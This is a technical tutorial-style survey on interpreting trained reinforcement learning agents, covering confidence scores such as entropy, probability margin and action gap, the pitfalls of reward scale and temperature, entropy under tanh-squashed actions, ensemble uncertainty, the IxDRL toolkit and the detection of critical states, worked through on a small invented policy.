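# Policy confidence, latent trajectories and decision boundaries in reinforcement learning agents

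## Policies, latent representations and the records the diagnostics need

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Agents that play video games or steer simulated robots usually choose actions with a neural network. Nobody writes down the rules the network follows, so researchers have to measure a trained agent to find out how it picks its actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on this problem and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of behaviour or a single action.

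Policy confidence measures how strongly an agent prefers its action in one situation. A latent trajectory is the path that the network's internal activity follows during a run, and a decision boundary is the place where the preferred action changes. All three can come from the same record of a trained agent at work. They are easy to over-read, so it helps to be exact about what goes into that record.

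### States, returns and values

Reinforcement learning problems are usually described as Markov decision processes. At each time step the environment is in a state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then returns a numerical reward $r$ and moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a crash or a time limit.

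The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards from the current step onward:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an episode with rewards 0, 0, 1 has a return of 0.81 from its first step and 0.9 from its second.

A policy $\pi$ is a function that maps a state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows the policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. For example, if $Q$ is 5 for left and 3 for right, and the agent goes left with probability 0.75, then $V$ is $0.75 \times 5 + 0.25 \times 3 = 4.5$.

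The agent often receives only part of the state, called an observation. For example, a single screen of an Atari game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

### How four common agents choose

Four training algorithms come up repeatedly in studies of trained agents, and they differ in what the network outputs.

- A deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, estimates $Q$ for every action and takes the action with the largest estimate, except that with a small probability $\epsilon$ it moves at random.
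- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trains a network to output a probability distribution over actions, and the agent draws its action from that distribution.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC), from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, is for continuous actions such as motor torques: the agent draws from a Gaussian distribution, and a tanh function squeezes the draw into the range from −1 to 1, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains.
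- Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), from Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, computes one continuous action with no distribution around it, and Gaussian noise joins that action only while the agent is exploring.

An agent's outputs limit which diagnostics apply to it. A PPO agent with a short list of actions outputs a probability for each action. A DQN agent outputs a Q-value for each action, in units of return, and any conversion to probabilities is the analyst's addition. SAC and TD3 agents have no list of actions to rank, so "the second-best action" has no obvious meaning for them.

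### From observation to action

Mnih and colleagues' Atari network, for example, receives a processed version of the game's colour frames, which are 210 by 160 pixels. Preprocessing turns each frame grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84, then stacks the last four frames, giving an input of 28,224 numbers. Stacking several frames makes movement visible to the network (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

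The input then passes through hidden layers, where each unit computes a weighted sum of outputs from the previous layer and applies a nonlinear function, here the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, reduce the 28,224 numbers to 2,592, and a fully connected layer reduces these to 256. The more recent version of the network in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same overall structure, but with three convolutional layers and a last hidden layer of 512 units.

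The vector of activations in a hidden layer is a latent representation. Unless otherwise stated, $h$ stands for the one in the last hidden layer. A final linear layer turns it into one score per action:

$$z = Wh + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix with one row of weights for each action and $b$ is a vector of constants, the biases. In a DQN the scores are the Q-values. In a PPO agent with discrete actions they are logits, unnormalised scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities:

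$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{z_b}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The agent either takes the most probable action (greedy choice) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampled choice).

Analysts usually inspect the last hidden layer for three reasons. In a network without side connections, the observation can influence the action only through $h$, so two observations with the same $h$ get the same scores. A single linear step turns $h$ into those scores, so the relation between latent representation and action is simple enough to calculate with. $h$ is also easier to handle than the observation because it has 256 numbers instead of 28,224.

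One drawback of this choice is that $h$ can move far in latent space without bringing the agent any nearer to a different action. A linear layer with 18 outputs, the most that any of Mnih and colleagues' games needed, responds to at most 18 independent directions of $h$. In a 256-unit layer, that leaves at least 238 independent directions along which $h$ can move without changing any score.

Earlier layers may also contain information that is missing from $h$. Suppose two screens differ only in an enemy's position and produce the same $h$. From $h$ alone, an analyst cannot tell whether the enemy's position never affected the network's activity or affected the early layers but was lost before $h$. These two faults might need different repairs.

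Saulières lists recurrent networks, which carry a vector forward from each step to the next, as a common choice where the agent cannot observe the full state. In such an agent, the same screen can lead to different actions when the carried vector differs. An analyst who saves only $h$ can still reproduce the action, but also needs the carried vector to explain why $h$ differed.

Some agents have two last hidden layers because they use separate networks to choose actions and estimate value. Schulman and colleagues used this design in their simulated-robot experiments, with a policy network that had two hidden layers of 64 units. The policy network's last hidden layer is the relevant one for questions about action choice. The value network's last hidden layer might well group states by expected return instead, and a map of it would look equally tidy.

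### A toy policy

Real latent representations are too long to work through by hand, so a small invented policy serves as the running example. Its $h$ has two components, $h_1$ and $h_2$, its biases are zero, and it has three actions:

$$z_{\text{left}} = 2h_1, \qquad z_{\text{stay}} = h_2, \qquad z_{\text{right}} = -h_1 - h_2$$

The rows of $W$ are therefore (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). One episode lasts three steps.

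| Step | $h$ | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | (0.8, 1.1) | 1.6 | 1.1 | −1.9 |
| 3 | (0.5, 1.3) | 1.0 | 1.3 | −1.8 |

Left has the largest logit at steps 1 and 2, and stay has the largest at step 3. One important way the toy is unrealistic is that any movement of $h$ changes the logit of left or of stay. In a network with 256 hidden units and a handful of actions, $h$ can move in many directions without changing any logit.

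### What to record in a rollout

A rollout is one recorded run of the agent in its environment. Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues built ARLIN, an open-source toolkit, at the research organisation MITRE (*Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance*, 2023). ARLIN stores the observation, action, reward, step number and an end-of-episode flag at every step, along with internal data from the network. MITRE's *Explainability Tutorial* for the toolkit collects 50,000 such steps from a PPO agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. *Graying the black box* (2016) reports recording 120,000 game states for its Atari agents in the order they were visited, with last-layer activations and value estimates.

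A record that is to support all three diagnostics needs somewhat more than any one of them does.

| Field | What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The network's exact input, stacked frames included | Nobody can look up the situation behind an odd data point |
| Activations | $h$, and any recurrent memory as it stood before the step | There is no latent trajectory |
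| Logits | The score of every action, or the Q-values in a DQN | There is no runner-up to compare the chosen action with |
| Value | The network's estimate of $V$ or $Q$ | There is no expected return to set against the actual one |
| Action | The action taken, and whether it had the top score | Random moves pass for the policy's preference |
| Reward | The environment's own reward, before any rescaling | The analyst cannot compute returns |
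| Step | The position within the episode | The path has no order |
| End of episode | A flag, and the cause: success, failure or time limit | The end of one episode joins up with the start of the next |

The value column needs the most care because it holds an estimate, sometimes of something other than the score. Mnih and colleagues replaced positive rewards with 1 and negative rewards with −1 during training, so their Q-values predict discounted counts of rewards, regardless of size. SAC's objective adds a bonus for randomness in the policy to the reward, and its values include that bonus.

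Value estimates can also be too high. Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, on two simulated walking tasks. They compared its average value estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes that started from states the agent had seen in training. The estimates were clearly higher than the returns. The reward column allows the same check on any other agent.

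The recording also depends on how the agent chooses actions while it runs. Haarnoja and colleagues trained SAC with sampled actions but evaluated it with the mean of the distribution, which generally earned more on a simulated four-legged robot. Fujimoto and colleagues also switched the noise off for evaluation. Mnih and colleagues evaluated with $\epsilon = 0.05$, so about one decision in twenty was a random draw. Greedy rollouts show the policy at its most consistent, but they stay near its usual path. Sampled rollouts leave that path more often and include states in which the agent has to recover from a poor move, which are often the states an analyst most wants to see. Neither is the correct sample in general, so it is better to choose based on how the agent will act in use, and a record should state which mode produced it.

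Starting states matter for a similar reason. Mnih and colleagues compared their agent with an older method whose deterministic policies got the same score every time. If the game is also deterministic and always begins in the same way, a hundred greedy episodes are identical and provide no more information than one. Episodes can vary through random starts, chance events in the environment, or sampled actions. Analysts can also place the agent in states they choose. To track Q-values during training, Mnih and colleagues used a fixed set of states that a random player had visited before training began. Using the same states makes the values comparable across training, though a random player seldom gets far into a game. Rollouts from chosen states show what the agent would do there, but not how often it would reach those states by itself.

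### Three questions behind the word "confidence"

Tapley and colleagues plot the highest probability in the agent's action distribution and call it confidence. MITRE's tutorial describes the same quantity as how certain the policy is that its action is correct. That description goes further than the number does. It slides from one question to another, and a third often travels with them:

1. How strongly does the agent prefer this action to the others?
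2. How likely is the action to succeed?
3. How familiar is the state, given what the agent met in training?

The network's output shows only the agent's preference among actions, and "action confidence" means only that from here on. This preference depends partly on training settings that have little to do with the agent's current situation. Haarnoja and colleagues found that small rewards left a SAC policy nearly uniform over actions, while large rewards made it nearly deterministic. Rescaling the reward changed how confident the agent looked, even though it does not change which behaviour earns the most reward.

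An analyst has to define success in terms of outcomes, such as a safe landing or a return above some threshold. PPO raises the probability of actions whose results exceeded the value estimate, so a high probability is some evidence that an action did better than the alternatives during training. But an action can be better than the alternatives and still fail. A lander falling too fast may have one clearly best action and crash anyway, while a lander safely on the ground may have several actions that are all harmless. Calibration is the degree to which probabilities match observed success rates, and checking it requires comparing them with outcomes.

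Judging whether a state is familiar to the agent also requires a record of the states it visited in training, or at least a good summary of them. Rollouts of the finished agent are a poor substitute, since the agent may rarely reach a state that it has learned to avoid. A strong preference for one action does not imply that the state is familiar either. Suppose a strange input drives the toy policy's representation to $h = (10, 10)$, far from anything in its episode. The logits become 20, 10 and −20. The gap between left and stay is ten times what it was at step 1, because the logits grow in proportion to $h$, whether or not the agent has ever met a similar state.

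The distinction affects how to read a low score. Tapley and colleagues offer three possible explanations: limited training, a difficult part of the environment, or a place where the action has no consequence. The first concerns familiarity, the second concerns success, and the third is harmless. An engineer would respond differently to each, but can't tell which applies from the score alone.

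## Computing confidence in a single state

An agent with discrete actions outputs a list of probabilities, and a confidence score reduces that list to one number. Analysts use several such scores, which usually, but not always, rank two states in the same order by the strength of the agent's preference. Some have no counterpart for agents that output Q-values or motor torques.

### Four scores for discrete actions

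Write $p_1$ for the largest action probability in state $s$, $p_2$ for the second largest, and $\lvert A\rvert$ for the number of actions.

| Score | Formula | All actions equal | One action certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | $p_1$ | $1/\lvert A\rvert$ | 1 |
| Probability margin | $p_1 - p_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Policy entropy | $H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$ | $\log \lvert A\rvert$ | 0 |
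| Normalised entropy | $H(s) / \log \lvert A\rvert$ | 1 | 0 |

Unlike the other scores, the two entropies are higher when the preference is weaker. They are measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms.

At step 1 of the toy episode the logits are 2, 1 and −2. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 0.135, which add up to 10.243. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.721 for left, 0.265 for stay and 0.013 for right. The margin is 0.721 − 0.265 = 0.456. The three actions contribute 0.236, 0.352 and 0.057 to the entropy, which comes to 0.645 nats. Dividing this by log 3, or 1.099, gives a normalised entropy of 0.587.

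| Step | Left | Stay | Right | Margin | Entropy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 | 0.456 | 0.645 | 0.587 |
| 2 | 0.611 | 0.371 | 0.018 | 0.240 | 0.743 | 0.676 |
| 3 | 0.415 | 0.560 | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.783 | 0.712 |

Every score shows the preference weakening at each step. None of them shows the switch from left to stay at step 3, because they measure only how strongly the policy prefers an action, not which action it prefers. A plot of confidence over time therefore needs to show the preferred action as well.

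Dividing the entropy by $\log \lvert A\rvert$ puts games with different numbers of actions on the same 0-to-1 scale, but it does not make them fully comparable. If an agent splits all its probability evenly between two actions, its entropy is 0.693 nats however many other actions there are. The normalised entropy is 0.5 in a game with four actions and 0.24 in a game with 18, so the same even split looks more confident in the larger game.

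### When the scores rank states differently

With only two actions, $p_1$ determines $p_2$, so all the scores rank states in the same order. With three or more, the scores can rank states differently, as they can for a state with action probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and another with (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

| Probabilities | Maximum | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.673 |
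| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.950 |

Suppose a policy assigns its three actions probabilities of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) in one state and (0.6, 0.4, 0) in another. The maximum probability is 0.6 in both, so by that measure the policy is equally confident in each. The margin between the two most likely actions is larger in the first state, which indicates higher confidence there. Entropy is lower in the second state, where one action has zero probability, and lower entropy indicates higher confidence.

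The right score depends on the question. The margin is useful for measuring how close the second-ranked action is to the first, since it reaches zero exactly where two actions tie for first. Entropy suits questions about how varied the agent's behaviour will be when it samples. Maximum probability is the share of visits to a state on which a sampling agent would take its most probable action. A greedy agent always takes that action, so for such an agent the probability describes only the network's output.

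### Doubling the weights

Doubling every number in the toy policy's weight matrix $W$ doubles all the logits. Their order stays the same, so the greedy action does not change for any $h$. At step 1 the logits become 4, 2 and −4. The probability of left rises from 0.721 to 0.881, the margin rises from 0.456 to 0.761, and the normalised entropy falls from 0.587 to 0.335.

This change would not affect how a greedy agent behaves, but an agent that samples its actions would go left more often. Neither agent has received new information about which action is better.

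This makes raw scores a poor basis for comparing agents. In both policies, step 2 is the last recorded step before the preferred action changes. At that step, the doubled policy gives left a probability of 0.731, slightly more than the original policy gives it at step 1. Comparing only those two numbers would make the doubled policy at step 2 seem more confident than the original at step 1.

The same problem arises when comparing checkpoints (copies of a network saved at different points in training). If confidence rises between two checkpoints, the agent may have learned to tell good actions from bad ones, or its logits may simply have grown. It is better to run both checkpoints on the same fixed set of states and count how often their greedy actions differ. If the actions hardly differ but the average margin has doubled, most of the change is in the scale of the logits.

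### Action gaps and softmax over Q-values

A DQN outputs expected returns, so its natural score is the action gap, the Q-value of the best action minus that of the second best:

$$G(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \max_{a \neq a^*} Q(s,a)$$

where $a^*$ is the best action. If Q is 5 for left and 3 for right, the gap is 2 units of return.

A small gap means that a small error in the estimates can change the choice. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, illustrate this with an agent that has an endless supply of cake. Eating cake earns a reward of 1 but half the time leads the agent to a bad state from which it cannot return. Abstaining earns no reward and leaves the agent in the same state. They set the value of the bad state so that eating cake is worse than abstaining by a small amount $\epsilon$.

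With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, abstaining is worth 0, and eating cake once and abstaining afterwards is worth −0.1. The action gap is therefore 0.1. If the agent's estimate overvalues cake by slightly more than that, the agent will eat cake at every opportunity, and its expected return will be −0.1 / (1 − 0.45), or about −0.18. The action gap measures the loss from a single wrong action followed by good ones, so it understates the loss from an error that the agent keeps repeating.

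The gap, like the logits of the toy policy, can grow while the best action stays the same. Bellemare and colleagues changed the training rule so that, when an action leaves the agent in the same state, the rule computes that action's value as if the agent will repeat it. In the cake problem, this widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.18, and abstaining is still best. They tested rules of this kind in DQN agents on 60 Atari games and report that these agents played significantly better than the original DQN. A wider gap can therefore be useful, but gaps from agents with different training rules don't measure the same quantity.

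Gaps also tend to be small when an agent makes many decisions per second. In the simulated bicycle task that Bellemare and colleagues used, each decision covers a hundredth of a second and a successful ride usually takes 50,000 steps or more. One wrong push on the handlebars has little effect if the next one corrects it. So a small gap might mean that the agent can't distinguish between two actions, or that choosing either one for a single step makes almost no difference.

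An analyst who wants a score between 0 and 1 may be tempted to put the Q-values through a softmax:

$$p_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The analyst picks the temperature $\tau$, which must be positive. For an agent with Q-values of 5 and 3, the better action gets a "probability" of 0.881 at a temperature of 1, 0.550 at 10 and 0.982 at 0.5, although the agent itself is the same in all three cases.

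Reward scale has the same effect, since only the ratio of Q to $\tau$ matters. If a game awarded ten points for each success instead of one, the Q-values would become 50 and 30, and at a temperature of 1 the score would round to 1.000. Mnih and colleagues' reward clipping changes both the scale of rewards and their relative sizes.

Changing the temperature can even reverse which of two states appears more confident. If one state has Q-values (1, 0, −10) and another has (1.5, 0, 0), their maximum probabilities are 0.731 and 0.691 at a temperature of 1, but 0.881 and 0.909 at a temperature of 0.5. The first state's third action has such a low Q-value that it has almost no effect on either result. Lowering the temperature gives more weight to the best action's lead over the runner-up and less to the number of competing actions.

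A DQN never draws its actions from a softmax over its Q-values, and its training does not determine the temperature $\tau$. It is usually better to report the action gap in units of return, next to the typical spread of Q-values in the recorded states. If a softmax is unavoidable, the caption should include $\tau$.

### Continuous actions

A robot that sets a motor torque can choose from infinitely many actions, each with probability zero, so maximum probability and margin don't apply. PPO and SAC agents typically output a Gaussian distribution for each motor, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The simplest confidence score is $\sigma$, because a smaller $\sigma$ means that samples stay closer to the mean.

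The entropy of a continuous distribution is its differential entropy. For a Gaussian it depends on $\sigma$ alone:

$$H = \log \sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e)$$

A Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 1 has an entropy of 1.42 nats, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an entropy of −0.88 nats. Entropy over a list of actions can't fall below zero, but *Global Sensitivity Analysis Based on Entropy* notes that differential entropy can, because a narrow probability density rises above 1. A negative value means only that the distribution is narrow in the chosen units. The Gaussian formula crosses zero at a standard deviation of about 0.24, which has no special significance. Measuring the action in units a hundred times smaller would add 4.6 nats to every state's entropy, so a state's entropy is informative only when compared with that of another state measured in the same units.

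Some PPO agents have no per-state score of this kind. Their network computes a mean for each state but learns one standard deviation per motor and uses it in every state, so the Gaussian's entropy is constant across states.

TD3's policy outputs a single action rather than a distribution over actions, so there is no spread to measure. The size of its exploration noise is not evidence of what the network computed, because an engineer sets it. Treating the policy as a zero-width Gaussian gives a differential entropy of minus infinity in every state, regardless of how familiar the state is or how good the action is.

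### How training rewards randomness

Many training methods keep the policy random so that the agent continues to try alternatives. PPO implementations often do this with an entropy bonus, which adds a small multiple of the policy's entropy to the quantity that training maximises. SAC includes an entropy bonus in its values, so an action also gains value if it leads to states where the agent can act randomly without losing much reward.

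The effect on confidence is easiest to see with a list of actions. If training maximises expected value plus $\alpha$ times entropy, the best distribution in a state is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}}$$

where Q includes the entropy terms from later steps. This is the softmax from the DQN discussion, but $\alpha$ was part of the training objective, whereas the analyst added $\tau$ afterwards. With Q-values of 5 and 3, the better action gets a probability of 0.881 when $\alpha$ is 1 and only 0.622 when $\alpha$ is 4. The formula also accounts for what Haarnoja and colleagues saw when they rescaled SAC's rewards. Ten times the reward has the same effect on the policy as a tenth of $\alpha$.

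When training includes an entropy bonus, two equally good actions get equal probability, so a low confidence score (a nearly uniform policy) suggests that the choice matters little according to the agent's value estimates. Without the bonus, nothing keeps those probabilities equal, and chance events in training might push the policy towards a strong preference for one action even though either would do. An analyst therefore needs to know the entropy setting before interpreting the scores. If an engineer reduced the bonus during training, confidence would probably rise for that reason alone.

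### Two places to measure the entropy of a bounded action

A Gaussian can produce values beyond the limits of a motor or muscle. The agent therefore draws an unbounded number $u$ from the Gaussian, then clips it or passes it through a tanh function to get the action $a$ that the robot executes. Confidence can be measured on the distribution of $u$ or of $a$, and the two results can differ greatly.

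For example, a policy might control a motor with a range of −1 to 1 by sampling $u$ with a standard deviation of 1 and applying tanh. If the mean of $u$ is 0, draws within two standard deviations produce actions from −0.96 to 0.96, nearly the whole range. If the mean is 5, even a draw two standard deviations below it produces 0.995. The entropy of $u$ is 1.42 nats in both cases, although the second policy holds the motor at almost full power nearly every time. The entropy of $a$ reflects this difference, at about 0.67 nats for mean 0 and about −7.2 nats for mean 5.

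*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO agents whose entropy bonus uses one distribution or the other. The main task used a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles, each taking a command between 0 and 1. An ordinary PPO agent with clipping walked well, but 89% of its muscle commands were within 0.05 of 0 or 1.

He and colleagues tested whether too much randomness was the cause by recalculating the commands for the states the agent had visited. With the standard deviation set to zero, 84% of commands would still have been near a limit. With the means moved to the centre of the range and the learned standard deviation kept, the figure was 78%. Either the means or the standard deviation alone was therefore enough to put most commands near a limit. Because 82% of the means lay outside the executable range, reducing the noise would not have brought those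 commands back inside it.

They then replaced clipping with tanh and trained agents with a bonus on the entropy of $u$, no bonus, or a bonus on the entropy of $a$. Each condition had three training runs of 145 million steps, and all other settings were the same. The percentages below are the share of commands within 5% of a limit.

| Bonus | As trained | Standard deviation set to zero | Means centred | Return when sampling | Return when using the mean |
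|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of $u$ | 71.4% | 60.7% | 51.8% | 13,829 | 899 |
| None | 29.8% | 25.7% | 1.5% | 16,011 | 9,154 |
| Entropy of $a$ | 18.8% | 11.6% | 2.4% | 15,539 | 5,001 |

The entropy of $u$ depends only on $\sigma$, so a bonus on it always pushes the standard deviation up and does not push the mean in either direction. The entropy of $a$ also depends on the mean, because it drops when tanh squashes the draws against a limit. Its derivative with respect to the mean is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[\tanh u]$, which is negative for a positive mean and positive for a negative one, so a bonus on the entropy of $a$ pulls the mean towards zero.

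The ordering was the same on a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions, using a different implementation of PPO. Commands were near a limit 45.6% of the time with the bonus on $u$, 23.6% with no bonus and 5.3% with the bonus on $a$. The ordering also held when every agent was scored on the same pool of states, so differences in which states the agents visited can't explain it.

Performance did not follow the same order. The walking agents earned the most reward with no bonus and the dog agents with the bonus on $a$, but three runs per condition are too few to settle which condition is better. A simple penalty on large means also kept the dog's commands away from the limits. The means were nearly the same as with the bonus on $a$, but the standard deviation was much smaller. These results all come from PPO in simulation, with one standard deviation per motor for all states and a single bonus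 size.

The last two columns of the table matter most for computing confidence. An agent can learn to rely on the noise in its actions, so the mean is not always its preferred action, with the standard deviation as hesitation around it. When the walking agents with the bonus on $u$ used their means alone, their return fell from 13,829 to 899. They had learned to walk with the noise, and the mean without it was a different and much worse controller. The dog agents had no such collapse, and most did at least as well without the noise. Each agent therefore has to be run with and without the noise to test whether the spread is dispensable.

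### Uncertainty about values

The randomness of a policy doesn't measure the uncertainty of the agent's value estimates. An agent that has visited a junction thousands of times may have reliable estimates showing that both roads are equally good, and choose between them at random, so its policy has high entropy. A TD3 agent outputs one action with no randomness, even in a state unlike anything in its training, where its value estimate may be worthless.

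*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) divides uncertainty about returns into two kinds, both distinct from the randomness of the policy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as the agent gathers more. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, such as a gust of wind, and no amount of data removes it.

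One common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several value networks, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. With $K$ networks,

$$\bar Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q_k(s,a), \qquad D(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(Q_k(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a)\right)^2}$$

Suppose three networks estimate the value of going left as 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 in one state and as 2, 5 and 8 in another. The average is 5 in both states, but the disagreement $D$ is 0.08 in the first and 2.4 in the second. If all three networks value going right at 3, the action gap of the averaged estimates is 2 in both states. The averaged gap doesn't show that one of the three networks prefers going right in the second state.

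The networks disagree because they start from different random weights and train on different samples of the data. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each network trains on its own subset of the data. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these networks are expected to produce similar values where data are plentiful and diverse values where they are scarce, and the main drawback is the amount of computation required. In a deep ensemble, the networks share the data but differ in their starting weights and training batches. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that earlier work found deep ensembles usually estimate the uncertainty of Q-values better than bootstrapping does. The same paper warns that ensemble estimates typically mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

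Clements and colleagues separate the two by having each network predict a range of possible returns in place of a single average. Each network outputs $N$ quantiles $y_1, \dots, y_N$, values that divide the predicted returns into equally likely bands. Two networks, A and B, are enough for an estimate:

$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i^A - y_i^B\right)^2, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \operatorname{cov}_i\left(y_i^A, y_i^B\right)$$

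In an example with two quantiles, if network A predicts (0, 10) and network B predicts (2, 12), the epistemic estimate is 2 and the aleatoric estimate is 25. The two predictions are similar, and both spread the outcome over a wide range. If A predicts (4, 6) and B predicts (14, 16), the epistemic estimate is 50 and the aleatoric estimate is 1, because each network predicts a nearly fixed outcome but the two outcomes are far apart.

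Clements and colleagues tested the separation of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on a small grid with a cliff. A path along the ledge had an expected return of 4.8 but a 5% chance that wind would blow the agent off, and a safe path always returned 4. Agents that penalised aleatoric uncertainty learned to take the safe path. A version that used the spread of one network's quantiles, which also includes epistemic uncertainty, took longer to find that path and fell more often during training. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses the same decomposition with a larger ensemble.

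However, disagreement can be low even in unfamiliar states. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) fitted ten networks to points in separate clusters along a line. The networks made similar predictions in the gaps between clusters, where they had no data. Adding a fixed random function to each network, chosen so that it varied enough across the gaps, restored the disagreement. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a state is familiar, although high disagreement is still a useful warning.

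Ensemble disagreement may also fail to reveal hazards the agent can't see. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a paper on simulated driving, uses an ensemble that predicts the next observation. It points out that a hidden vehicle may cause no disagreement among the ensemble's members if what the car can see is easy to predict.

Researchers also have to plan for an ensemble before training, because a rollout of a single finished agent does not contain one. If they train extra value networks on that rollout afterwards, the networks' disagreement reflects only what the rollout covers. TD3 has two value networks, but both learn from the same data towards the same targets, so their agreement is weak evidence of confidence.

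### The confidence measure in IxDRL

IxDRL is an open-source toolkit that computes several of these quantities at every step of an episode. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, built it at the research institute SRI International to help people judge what an agent can and can't do. For discrete actions, its Confidence score is normalised entropy, flipped and stretched to run from −1 to 1:

$$C(s) = 1 - 2\,\frac{H(s)}{\log \lvert A\rvert}$$

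A uniform policy scores −1 and a deterministic one scores 1. The toy policy scores −0.17 at step 1. Doubling its weights raises the score to 0.33, which changes the sign without changing any greedy action. A score of zero means that entropy is half its maximum, and it does not separate confident decisions from unconfident ones.

For continuous actions, the toolkit replaces normalised entropy with a dispersion coefficient derived from entropy. Such a coefficient is useful because differential entropy can be negative and so can't measure randomness by itself, as *Variability Measures of Positive Random Variables* explains. The paper describes one remedy, which converts the entropy into a value that is always positive, the standard deviation of an exponential distribution with the same entropy.

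Two other IxDRL scores, riskiness and familiarity, overlap with the measures above. Riskiness is meant to flag states where a wrong action would have serious consequences. For value-based agents, Sequeira and Gervasio recommend the difference between the best and the worst Q-value, which is in units of return. For policies that output probabilities, the toolkit uses twice the probability margin minus 1, which gives −0.09 at the toy's first step. That version again measures the policy's preference among actions, not the consequences of a wrong one. Familiarity uses an ensemble of networks that predict the next state, and it falls as their predictions diverge.

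Sequeira and Gervasio ran the toolkit on 1,000 episodes from each of three agents. One controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and performed very well, with an average return of 3,415. Its average Confidence was −0.8, close to the bottom of the scale, while its Familiarity was close to the top. An agent for a StarCraft II combat task had a middling Confidence of about 0 and achieved its main objective in only 36% of episodes. Ranking these two agents by Confidence would put the less successful one first. The Hopper agent's low score may be partly due to the entropy term in SAC, the algorithm used to train it.

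The score was more informative within the Hopper agent's own episodes. Confidence about the foot joint rose and fell with each hop, peaking at about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and falling lowest in mid-air. Sequeira and Gervasio's explanation is that moving the foot has little effect when it isn't touching the ground, which would make the low confidence in mid-air harmless.

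## What a confidence score predicts

If Sequeira and Gervasio are right about why the Hopper agent's confidence fell in mid-air, the score reflected how much the choice of action mattered at that moment. Analysts also use confidence scores to forecast success and to flag unfamiliar states. A score can work well for one of these purposes and badly for another, so each use needs its own test.

### Finding states where the action matters

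*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) defines a critical state as one where the agent's choice of action matters greatly. A self-driving car on an empty highway can drift slightly left or right with no effect on the journey. If a car in front brakes hard, the self-driving car has to slow down at once, so that state is critical.

They give two rules for finding critical states from an agent's outputs. The entropy rule flags a state when the policy entropy falls below a threshold $t$ that the analyst chooses:

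$$H(s) < t$$

The value rule flags a state when the best action is much better than the average action:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{\lvert A\rvert}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

The left-hand side is the expected loss from taking one action uniformly at random and then returning to the policy. With Q-values of 5 and 3, it is 1.

An agent trained only to maximise return may end up with a nearly deterministic policy in every state, in which case the entropy rule flags every state. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with SAC, whose entropy bonus discourages such policies.

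Even then, they found the value rule more reliable, because a policy can gain entropy by exploiting features of the environment such as action clipping. If a Gaussian steering policy's mean is far beyond the steering limit, clipping turns almost every sample into the same sharp turn but doesn't change the Gaussian's entropy. The entropy rule could therefore miss a state in which the car almost always swerves.

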